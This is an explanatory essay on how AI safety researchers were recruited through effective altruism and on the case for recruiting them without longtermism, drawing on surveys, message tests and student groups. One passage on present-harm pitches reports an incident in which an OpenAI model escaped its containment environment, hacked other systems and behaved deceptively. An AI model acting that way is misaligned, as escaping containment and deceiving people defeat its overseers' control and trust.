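# Recruiting AI safety researchers without effective altruism or longtermism

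## How effective altruism supplied AI safety researchers, and what changed after 2022

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the technical work is called alignment, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as finding ways to make AI do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under continuing human control. People in the field distinguish this from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. The two can be hard to tell apart in a given project, and they require largely the same skills, so people trained for one can often take jobs in the other.

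According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, credits much of that growth to field-building, which means bringing people into a research field, then training, funding and connecting them. It does this work itself, so it is not a neutral judge of how much the work achieved. But there is little doubt that most of the early recruiting took place inside effective altruism.

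Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and comparison between causes to find and do what helps others most. Its members have put money and careers into global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. Comparing causes sets it apart from ordinary charity. Someone who already cares about malaria is supposed to ask whether their money or career would do more good elsewhere, and to switch if it would.

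For many of the movement's leading thinkers, the comparison led to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If future people matter as much as present ones and could vastly outnumber them, then an event that prevents them from existing is far worse than its immediate death toll. This reasoning drew attention to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Many students encountered the reasoning applied to AI in two books by Oxford philosophers, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

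Most people in EA did not start out focused on the far future. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a survey of the movement at large, found that global poverty was still the highest-rated cause. Respondents who said they were more engaged gave more support to longtermist causes. This is consistent with the movement attracting people through global poverty and gradually turning them towards the far future, but the same pattern would appear if people who disliked longtermism became less involved.

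### The older route

Students who came into AI safety this way usually encountered EA first. They typically started at a campus EA group, which ran talks, dinners and an introductory reading course with weekly discussions. Those who became interested in AI could then take a more specialised reading course. Next came either a one-to-one advice call with 80,000 Hours or a conference, EA Global or a regional EAGx event, where students could talk to people already working on AI safety. After that there might be an internship, a summer fellowship or a small personal grant, and then a job.

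*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects career stories that show the steps in practice. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety field-building, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and admits to cherry-picking the stories to some extent. Catherine Brewer found 80,000 Hours through an internet search about careers before university. At Oxford, Brewer joined the EA group, made friends there who worried about AI, and argued with them a good deal. Someone from the group suggested a summer research fellowship. Brewer did that, then a second fellowship, in AI governance, and then took a job at Open Philanthropy.

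Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, spent time with the EA group at Cambridge while expecting to go into finance. AI safety struck Nanda as "kind of weird and vague". A call with 80,000 Hours in the second year of university persuaded Nanda to stop demanding certainty before trying the field, and led to introductions to people working in it, some of whom Nanda already knew. Even so, Nanda nearly accepted an offer from the trading firm Jane Street before choosing a year of three AI safety internships. By Nanda's own account, the research from those internships was worth little, but they made AI safety feel like a real career. The AI company Anthropic then offered Nanda a job.

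In both stories, friends, introductions and an easy way to try the job had a more visible influence than the philosophy, though the philosophy was also present. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research fellowship MATS, helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland during his physics doctorate and ranks that group first among the influences on his career. He says it gave him, among other things, a community whose values he endorses and the movement's standard method of comparing causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. So the older route recruited people and taught them prioritisation (choosing what to work on by how much good each option is expected to do) at the same time, often through the same friends.

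### What the funder's surveys found

The best evidence of how commonly AI safety researchers entered the field through effective altruism comes from two surveys that Coefficient Giving ran when it was called Open Philanthropy.

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy ran an invitation-only survey of people whose careers its staff and advisers expected to do a great deal of good. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, and 217 people answered. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents had first heard of EA or neighbouring ideas at an average age of 20. The survey asked how much each of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them. University groups received 65 to 75% of the credit respondents gave to EA groups, and the groups at just four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40 to 55%. On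 one measure that also let respondents credit people they had dealt with in person, those people received roughly 30% of the total, more than written works and meeting places combined.

Rose acknowledges that the data come mainly from success stories, so they offer little evidence about people who started towards this work and turned away, or whom EA put off from the start. Rose also notes that most of the effects date from 2015 to 2018, and that the survey covered longtermist careers generally, not just AI safety.

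The 2023 survey sits closer to AI. Its respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at the main technical, policy and field-building organisations, and people early in their careers who looked promising to the funder. One question asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path. They could write anything, and some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", so an organisation had to compete with family and temperament for a place. The largest entries, with some smaller ones for comparison, were these:

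| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | Number (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 2% | 5 |

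Among the leading entries, MacAskill, Singer, Bostrom and Ord are philosophers whose books many people in EA read early on. Yudkowsky, the exception, has argued since the 2000s that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. His readers gathered on the forum LessWrong, whose membership partly overlaps with EA's. Very few people named the two programmes at the bottom, which teach AI safety directly.

Bergal also reports that 60% of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that the funder's own team was supporting. This number needs more care than the others because the funder found its respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, and because people answering a grantmaker's questionnaire may well have had its projects in mind. Both problems push the 60% upwards. Bergal acknowledges them and says the team tries to correct for them when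 it uses the data.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the total, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* partly supports it. A different organisation ran that survey, and its community results come from roughly ten times as many people as the funder's survey of that year. The same two institutions came out near the top, with 37.1% of respondents naming the 80,000 Hours website among the largest influences on their ability to do good and 25.6% naming EA groups. This result applies only loosely to AI safety, because the respondents were members of EA at large and almost a third of them named the charity evaluator GiveWell.

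The table's leading entry, "university group", does not separate EA groups from groups devoted to AI safety. Bergal writes that the groups that mattered historically could be either kind, so EA may not account for the whole 25%. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS and the online course were new, so their 2% is almost no evidence of how much they matter now.

A place in someone's top four also doesn't show what the person would have done had the programme not recruited them. Brewer guesses that having friends at Oxford who already thought about AI saved about six months in coming to take it seriously, though it also led to Brewer's first fellowship. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and a fellowship with a much faster start but thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway. A survey of this kind would count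 both as successes, but part of the programme's effect in each case was that they started sooner.

### Two events in November 2022

The first setback for the older route was financial. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the best-known donors in EA. Its philanthropic arm included the Future Fund, a very well-funded longtermist fund that opened to the public in late February 2022 and lasted less than nine months. *Future Fund June 2022 update* (Beckstead, 2022) gives the fund's purpose as "to improve humanity's long-term prospects".

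FTX collapsed in early November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and told grantees in a public statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Beckstead, 2022, *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned*). MacAskill, the philosopher most closely associated with longtermism, was one of the five signatories. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the next day that the team had resigned over possible "deception or dishonesty" at the company. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he is serving 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*).

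The fund's collapse immediately left some people without funding partway through a career change. Open Philanthropy took applications from these individuals and recommended $753,162 to support their transitions. The scandal also damaged EA's reputation, which gave anyone recruiting for AI safety a new reason to do so under a different name.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Before that, an ordinary student had little reason to think about advanced AI, and an EA group was one of the few places where people discussed working on its dangers as a career. Afterwards, advanced AI was widely discussed. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest that large language models produced, but maintains that the field would have grown much less without active recruiting.

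Bergal's impression is that before 2023 many more of the people now doing valuable AI safety work came in through EA, whereas now it is more common for people to "encounter AI safety right away". Bergal gives no figures. A forum post, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, illustrated the same change with two diagrams, which showed AI safety largely within EA until about 2022 and largely outside it afterwards. Its author called the sketch rough speculation, and one commenter asked what it was based on besides intuition. Another commenter had met someone at EA Global in London in 2023 who had completed an AI safety fellowship before learning that EA conferences covered the subject.

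Adam Kaufman, whose story Bergal also tells, entered the field directly. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety team, where he made most of his close friends. At one of the team's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research organisation Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. His path was nearly the same as the older route, except that an AI safety group replaced the EA group. General reading has shifted in a similar way. The recent popular works that Bergal picks out, such as the forecast *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are about AI itself rather than how to do the most good.

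The FTX fund's team resigned only twenty days before ChatGPT appeared, so comparing the years before and after 2022 cannot separate the effects of FTX's collapse from those of ChatGPT. Some of the programmes that let people enter the field directly were also older than both events. BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses, dates from 2021, and Kidd had already been through the MATS pilot before he began leading the programme in late 2022. These programmes would probably have drawn in people with no interest in EA eventually, and the events of November 2022 brought them many more such people at once.

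Routes into AI safety changed more than the funding did. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which gave away over $150 million in 2025, funds MATS and BlueDot as well as 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences. A student can now enter AI safety without hearing the word "longtermism", but their stipend may come from a funder that used to describe this kind of grantmaking as building the EA community.

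### Two meanings of "near-term"

Recruiters who leave out longtermism often say the "near-term" case for AI safety is strong enough alone. "Near-term" has two meanings here, and people switch between them without noticing.

A "near-term" AI risk can mean a catastrophe that could arrive within the lifetimes of people now living. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* uses the term this way, writing that many AI safety people in EA do not accept the movement's wider philosophy and "are simply focused on a near-term existential threat". The term can also refer to harms that AI already causes or will soon cause, such as fraud, misuse and systems that fail when someone relies on them. Within EA, "neartermist" describes whom a cause is meant to benefit and need not refer to AI, as when Rethink Priorities contrasts "neartermist causes" with longtermist ones.

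Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate when a danger might arrive from why someone cares about it. A longtermist can believe that AI may cause human extinction within ten years and care mainly about the generations who would then never be born. Someone with no interest in those generations can hold the same belief and care about their own children. Despite their different moral views, they could sensibly work on the same research project to prevent extinction. A present-generation pitch appeals to people like the second by arguing that catastrophe threatens people alive today.

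Recruiting people by pointing to harms that AI causes now or will cause soon may lead them away from research on far more capable systems. A student who joins because chatbots help swindlers could spend a useful career on fraud detection without ever asking whether such a system would let its operators switch it off. The two concerns overlap in some areas. Someone worried about criminals who use AI to break into hospital computers today may want much the same defences as someone worried about an AI-assisted attack on a whole country's infrastructure. But a recruit concerned only with current harms may see no reason to work on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, while one worried about future systems has a strong reason to start.

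## Making the case for AI safety work without longtermism

In April 2022, before FTX collapsed, the blogger Scott Alexander argued for leaving longtermism out of the pitch. His post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), started from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such AI might kill everyone, anyone under about 50 had reason to worry about their own life. Yet much EA discussion began by asking people to give descendants in the year 30,000 the same moral weight as themselves. Alexander thought this was an inefficient way to interest people in a danger that might kill "you and everyone you know".

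Alexander also doubted that the two outlooks often lead to different choices, and had to invent a case where they do. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for people alive today, and only a longtermist has a clear reason to prefer preventing the war. Real choices seldom look like this. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of apocalypse is worth as much as saving 7,000 people alive today, which good global health charities could do for about $30 million. Alexander expected that spending $30 million on preventing catastrophe could probably cut the risk by much more than one in a million.

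In a 2022 essay called "Simplify EA Pitches to 'Holy Shit, X-Risk'" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Neel Nanda argued that a recruiter needs to establish either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, or that biological threats such as engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda offered both figures as lower bounds, and gave a personal estimate of 10 to 20% for AI.

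Nanda works full time on AI risk without identifying as a longtermist, and gives people alive now more weight than distant generations. The essay's advice is mostly about persuasion. A 1% chance of extinction already sounds strange, and each further premise gives the listener another chance to reject the argument. An introductory course could still cover longtermism, but only after explaining the danger itself.

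The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar view in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022). He argued that the controversial part of the case is the factual claim that current AI research has a significant chance of causing extinction within 20 to 40 years, and that adding that people should try hard to prevent this makes it no more controversial. He gave the example of someone who, while looking into a bed-net programme, discovers a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity. That person would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but would not need to persuade them of the moral outlook that had led to the bed nets.

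Claire Zabel's *EA and Longtermism* (2023) turned the argument into advice for recruiters. It carried more weight than an ordinary forum post because Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist community-building, though it gave a personal hypothesis, not the funder's policy. Zabel wrote it as a memo in July 2022, before FTX failed. Its main claim is that EA and longtermism are no longer "cruxes" for the work, meaning beliefs that would change someone's decision if they gave them up.

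Zabel asked people in the movement to imagine waking up with no memory of how it grew and then learning that extinction might be close. They probably wouldn't decide that the best way to find help was to teach EA or longtermism first. Some people might nod along to those ideas, find them too utilitarian or abstract, and do something else. Direct recruiting had also become easier since about 2012, as AI visibly improved, more credible people voiced concern, and COVID-19 made large disasters easier to imagine. Zabel also felt it was somewhat dishonest to introduce people to a broad philosophy of doing good while expecting them to end up in one particular field.

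Zabel recommended shifting a medium-sized share of recruiting effort for a few years while keeping the EA route strong. Zabel's best counterargument was that relatively few people working full time on AI or biological risk had come in through concern about existential risk alone. This is weak evidence because, by Zabel's account, most recruiters had spent the previous decade leading with EA. Critics in the comments worried more about what would happen after such a shift. Nick Laing doubted that "we're all going to die" could keep people committed the way a developed philosophy does. Another commenter said that if EA had reduced its message to "effective charities are effective" in the early 2010s, it might have taken much longer to notice AI.

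### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill replied to Alexander as the first reviews of his own book, *What We Owe the Future*, were coming in. He wrote that many people hate the idea of AI risk and associate it with technology executives or doomsday cults. Most people who work on existential risk think AI accounts for most of it, so a pitch about existential risk soon becomes a pitch about AI. Longtermism, by contrast, had been getting fairly good press.

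The evidence for this was thin, and came largely from reactions to the book and on Twitter. There was also some earlier message testing by Rethink Priorities, in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with the educated public, but it hadn't included a message about AI risk. MacAskill didn't claim much certainty, and proposed promoting both ideas to see which caught on with whom.

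MacAskill's other objection was that recruiters should promote their goals, because the best means of reaching them can change. Someone who cuts back on meat for their health may eat less beef and more chicken, which doesn't help an animal campaigner. Similarly, someone who takes up AI safety work only to prevent extinction may lose interest if AI progress slows, or may ignore the possibility that humanity keeps control of AI and then uses it to lock in bad values. They may also decide that the benefits of advanced AI for people alive today outweigh a small risk, and try to speed it up.

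A critic of Nanda's essay later put numbers on this last possibility. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction and a ten-year pause would halve it. Around 68 million people will die in each of those years. If medicine developed with AI could have saved them, the pause would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point but lead to 680 million deaths, more than 8% of everyone alive. This is very generous to AI, since it assumes the new medicine would prevent every death from the first year. Nanda still agreed that long pauses look much worse to someone who isn't a longtermist, but replied that most people would mind extinction for reasons beyond the number of deaths, such as what it would mean for their grandchildren, and that technical safety research doesn't delay the medicine. The present-generation pitch is therefore a stronger argument for safety research than for a long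 pause in AI development.

Nanda replied directly to MacAskill that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI risk at some point. Someone who accepts them rarely needs longtermism as well, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. This seems right about how to get a person started, but it doesn't address what that person will choose to work on when circumstances change.

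Some work does appear to need longtermism. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a forum post that broadly sides with Nanda, makes an exception for projects that aim to improve the far future rather than ensure that humanity reaches it. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) described EA organisations shifting from the language of longtermism to that of global catastrophic risk, and mildly opposed the shift. Barnes thought it might bring in more resources but harm longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes and make the community's reasoning worse.

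### Comparing a safety career with saving lives now

Even if AI might kill everyone, preventing this may not be the best use of a particular person's career. Yglesias mentions that the forecaster Eli Lifland stress-tested the argument and concluded that existential risk is the priority only if future people count. Otherwise, malaria or factory farming may take priority.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need longtermism to justify spending much more on avoiding nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's price with the value of preventing deaths and damage, already supports this spending. They also argue that longtermism is the wrong guide for democratic governments because it "overshoots", justifying extreme sacrifices by the present generation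 to reduce existential risk.

But governments in rich countries will pay millions of dollars to prevent one expected death, while a donor can save a life from malaria for about $5,000. A safety measure can easily be cost-effective by a government's standard but not by a donor's. A commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, evidently Thornley, makes this point against the easy version of the present-generation pitch. On the more optimistic of Shulman and Thornley's calculations, reducing existential risk saves a present person's life for about $9,000. The same money would save about two people from malaria or, for someone who counts animals, could reduce the suffering of 12.6 million shrimp.

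Another commenter called this clearly wrong. If it took $26 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, to cut existential risk by one percentage point, the price would be $325 per present life. The two estimates differ almost thirtyfold, mainly because the commenters disagree about how much each dollar reduces the risk. Nobody in the exchange claimed to know, and one participant conceded that all such estimates have to be "a little vibes-based".

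The same comparison applies to careers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 extra people spend their careers on AI safety and together cut the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82 million lives in expectation (the number of people multiplied by the change in probability), or 8,200 per career. If one of these people had instead taken a well-paid job and donated $50,000 a year for 40 years, the $2 million would have saved 400 lives at $5,000 each. The safety career would save about twenty times as many lives, even giving no weight to future generations.

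The present-generation case works for an altruist but not as an appeal to self-interest. The same career lowers the worker's own risk of death by one in a million, far less than wearing a seat belt does. Among twenty friends and relatives, the expected number of lives saved is only 0.00002. "You and everyone you know" may get a student's attention, but almost the whole reason to choose the career is the billions of people the student doesn't know.

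The two careers break even if the 10,000 workers cut the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, because 400 lives per worker comes to 4 million, or roughly 0.05% of the world's population. Whether they would do even that much is the most disputed input. No one has measured it, and the calculation also assumes that none of the work makes things worse. At Thornley's $9,000 per life, $2 million of effort saves about 220 people, fewer than the 400 from the malaria career.

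Several other inputs could move the result:

- **Average and marginal recruits.** The 8,200 figure is an average. Yglesias expects the typical person's extra effort to bring rapidly diminishing returns, in which case the ten-thousandth recruit adds much less than the hundredth.
- **Replacement.** If someone equally good would have taken the job, the recruit adds only the difference between them.
- **Salaries.** The example treats the researcher as free. If a funder pays $150,000 a year that would otherwise have gone to malaria programmes, the career costs another 1,200 lives, and the break-even rises to about 0.2 points.
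- **The alternative.** Few people give away $50,000 a year. For most recruits the realistic alternative saves far fewer than 400 lives, which lowers the bar.

A longtermist can rely on much less precise estimates, because if the people who would never be born also count, a far smaller reduction in risk is enough for AI safety work to beat malaria work. The case that leaves them out may well succeed, but it depends on an estimate that informed people disagree about by an order of magnitude or more.

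### Tests of which messages people prefer

Alexander, Nanda and MacAskill were arguing partly about what would appeal to strangers, but had very little data. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies on the question. In the most useful one, about 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several ideas and causes, and rated how much they liked each on a seven-point scale.

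| Idea | Average liking | Share expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | n/a |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Respondents also wanted to learn more about catastrophic risk and AI safety than about longtermism, which came last. In a separate sample of about 2,100 American adults, longtermism did badly whether people saw only the word, only a description, or both. It did somewhat better with younger people, but still not well.

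This counts against MacAskill's guess that longtermism would be at least as popular, but it doesn't show why longtermism was less popular. The American survey's description of longtermism mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while its description of catastrophic risk named concrete threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities warns that another longtermist message might do better. Respondents also rated several items side by side, which encourages comparison, and liking an idea doesn't mean they would join a movement.

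The results also don't support the blunter wording that Alexander and Nanda favoured, because "AI safety" sounds much milder than "you might die". Another pilot tested tone by showing about 1,400 American adults one of two descriptions of each cause, with about 700 people per version. For AI, the mild version referred to ensuring safety "through research and regulation", and the more controversial one mentioned the extinction of humanity. People generally liked the more controversial versions less, with large gaps for digital sentience and factory farming and none for pandemics or climate change.

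MacAskill was right, though, that these reactions are hard to predict. Before publishing, Rethink Priorities asked users of the prediction site Manifold to forecast six of the results, and they got four wrong. For instance, they gave a 72% chance that the British public would like effective giving more than AI safety.

Most people will endorse a statement about extinction if they only have to agree with it. In an earlier survey, 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common objection among those who disagreed was that other problems mattered more. This objection came from 36% of them, or fewer than one in ten of all respondents. Climate change came up especially often.

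Existential risk ranked last of six themes in a survey testing which messages would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth. The method forces a ranking, so a message can finish last and still persuade some people.

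Recruiters face a bigger difficulty, which Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. Early warnings of mortal danger did move the people now working in AI safety, and those people may be unusual. A research fellowship needs a few hundred people with rare skills rather than the large numbers a petition needs, and a message that fails to move most of the public may be the one that reaches those few hundred. An average over a thousand adults can't settle this, and none of these experiments measured whether anyone applied for a course or changed jobs.

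*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts different texts on AI safety and asked for their opinions before and after reading. The experts mostly liked the texts, and liked an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. Their concern about AI risk rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the reading had caused the increase. If this result is typical, the choice of introductory text may affect experts' views less than the debate about pitches assumes.

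### Starting from present harms

A recruiter can avoid discussing both extinction and longtermism by talking only about harms that AI causes now or will cause soon. This current-harm pitch could reach a larger audience, and people need to take very little on trust to accept it. Messages about jobs and children did well in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which suggests that the larger audience exists, at least for political campaigns.

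Starting with present problems may also prepare people to accept claims about catastrophic risk. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most persuasive order was to begin with present problems, such as harm to children, then describe a recent incident, and then discuss future catastrophe. The first round relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. These worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. The second round replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants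 had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that the first groups had treated as conjecture now seemed plausible.

Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of it. The participants were also ordinary voters considering regulation. Still, the finding fits Zabel's expectation that direct recruiting would get easier as the evidence of danger improved. Recruiters in late 2026 can describe a case of an AI system escaping human control, whereas in 2022 they had to ask students to imagine one.

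The harm that a pitch leads with affects whom it attracts. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, women responded especially strongly to messages about children, 25-to-34-year-olds to inequality, and Trump voters and the oldest groups to weapons of mass destruction. Experts also disagree about which risks are most worrying. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. AI safety can use both security engineers and social scientists, but for different jobs. A pitch about cyberattacks will probably bring in the engineers, and one about disinformation may appeal more to the social scientists.

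Roughly, the pitch supports research that would still be worth doing if AI stopped improving tomorrow. This includes fraud detection, better filters against misuse, more reliable medical software and, after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, research on containing and monitoring AI agents. It mostly excludes research on supervising far more capable systems. The case for working on present harms also depends on how that work compares with fighting malaria. To match the donor in the earlier example, a career spent reducing AI-assisted fraud would have to do as much good as saving 400 lives, and few people who take up such work have made that calculation.

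Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about present harms will lead to measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that the anger could just as easily lead only to age limits for chatbots. Recruits, too, may keep working on the problem that first drew them in rather than move on to catastrophic risks.

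Zabel's worry about honesty applies to a recruiter who invites people to work on preventing fraud but plans to redirect them to extinction risk. This is no more candid than inviting them into EA, and the recruits may well object when they find out.

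## Student groups devoted to AI safety

Many campuses now have a student group that works only on AI safety and runs separately from any effective altruism (EA) group, which gives recruiters a place to make their case without EA. *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024), which collects the opinions of organisers from 13 such groups, counts about 70, up from almost none a few years earlier. Many began as offshoots of EA groups and have since become more independent.

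### A year at Harvard and MIT

Two of the largest AI safety student groups are Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST), which dates from spring 2022, and MIT AI Alignment. Both start each semester with an introductory course they call a fellowship, which is a reading group with free dinner.

At MIT the course lasts eight weeks. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, groups of about ten students meet weekly with two facilitators in the group's office and have no work outside the meetings. They discuss how fast AI is improving, the evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, and what researchers and policymakers are doing about it. They also discuss careers. Applicants need no background in machine learning.

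The *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* run by Harvard's group, AISST, expects participants to know the basics of machine learning already, and they often read research papers. The group has typically had over a hundred applicants a semester and accepted around half. It also runs a policy course on questions such as how regulators could check a new AI system for dangerous capabilities. MIT's group recommends this course to its own students.

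People who finish an introductory course can apply for membership. At MIT the application takes about an hour, and the group's board decides case by case. Members can use the office day and night, run experiments on the group's computers and meet weekly to discuss new research. A bootcamp between semesters teaches students to write machine-learning code and reproduce published papers.

The two groups hold a joint weekend retreat each semester, where students meet people who already work in the field. In *Are we cooked?*, the Carnegie Mellon student edwardf8 (2026) describes going to the March 2026 retreat expecting to disagree with much of it. A speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill over a billion people under various scenarios. Several talks suggested that AI might automate research within two or three years. On the second day, the student thought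 and talked about this from ten in the morning until five the next morning. Other participants questioned whether an academic career would have enough impact in the time left. The student went home still planning on graduate school and still in favour of strict regulation, but less sure that working for an AI company was wrong.

The groups' own research projects are mostly for practice. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups paired 20 students with mentors. One organiser guessed that almost none of them had done research before, and told students that some of the projects were probably no use for alignment. AISST (2024) counted more than 24 papers and policy works that its members had released in a single summer. But those members were spread across San Francisco, London, Washington and elsewhere that summer, so the group itself probably supervised few of these works.

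Other groups have found research harder to run. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative set up six projects mentored by its own organisers and expects only two to produce anything publishable, mainly because nobody had enough time. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that organisers generally agreed it was better to refer members to outside programmes such as MATS or SPAR, which matches newcomers with research mentors online. A group can then spend its time on activities that have to happen on campus.

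### Leading with the technical problem

The Harvard and MIT groups grew in three months from about 15 students who read papers together once a week into two large organisations, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022). More than 230 people applied for the introductory course and about 130 enrolled. Around 60 were still attending late in the semester, when the organisers wrote their account. The Harvard Crimson reported that by March 2023 the Harvard group had 35 members from the two universities.

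The organisers attributed some of this to their pitch, which differed from all the ones Alexander, Nanda and MacAskill were debating. They presented alignment mainly as an unusually interesting technical problem that was also extremely important. They advertised through advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They made the moral argument later, in discussions and at social events.

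The groups had over a dozen organisers who each gave more than ten hours a week, and all but one of the reading-group facilitators had done research on the topic they taught. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records a later grant of $1.17 million for the two groups' running costs. It is hard to say how much of the groups' success came from the pitch and how much from the food, the office and the attention of PhD students.

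Organisers still disagree about how technical their courses should be. Harvard and MIT participants liked the material on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) best, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had dropped out, so the organisers wanted to move technical topics earlier. Organisers at Georgia Tech are instead cutting technical detail and spending more time on why AI safety matters, after a year in which only half of those who started the technical course finished it, compared with 85% for the policy course.

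### Five times as many applications

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of group is Kuhan Jeyapragasan's *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" stands for community building. Jeyapragasan had helped set up the MIT group and had earlier run Stanford's EA group. Over the previous year, AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with similar outreach. The ratio was higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. The AI safety programmes attracted about two dozen students who had significant research experience or had done very well in international competitions, such as the mathematics and science olympiads, while the EA programmes attracted very few. Graduate students and professors were also much more willing to get involved in AI safety than in EA.

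Jeyapragasan reported roughly the same pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly smaller ratios. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon also saw a lot of interest in AI safety, and little overlap between the people who came to AI safety events and those who came to EA events. This suggests that the AI safety groups were reaching new people.

An AI safety group at a university like MIT seems very likely to attract more technically skilled students than an EA group does. But the numbers come from one organiser, who had helped build the more successful programme, and from a handful of elite universities. The post doesn't say how it measured outreach. The numbers are also from the year of ChatGPT, when anything about AI was easier to advertise than before.

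Application counts also don't measure how many people go on to careers in AI safety. The 2022 programmes lost the most participants at MIT, which the organisers blamed on a late start, the lack of an office and perhaps a local dislike of reading groups. Even if an AI safety programme gets five times as many applications as an EA programme, the two will produce the same number of AI safety researchers if the EA applicants are five times as likely to become one. Nobody had measured either rate. Jeyapragasan acknowledged that the AI safety groups were too new to show whether early enthusiasm would last.

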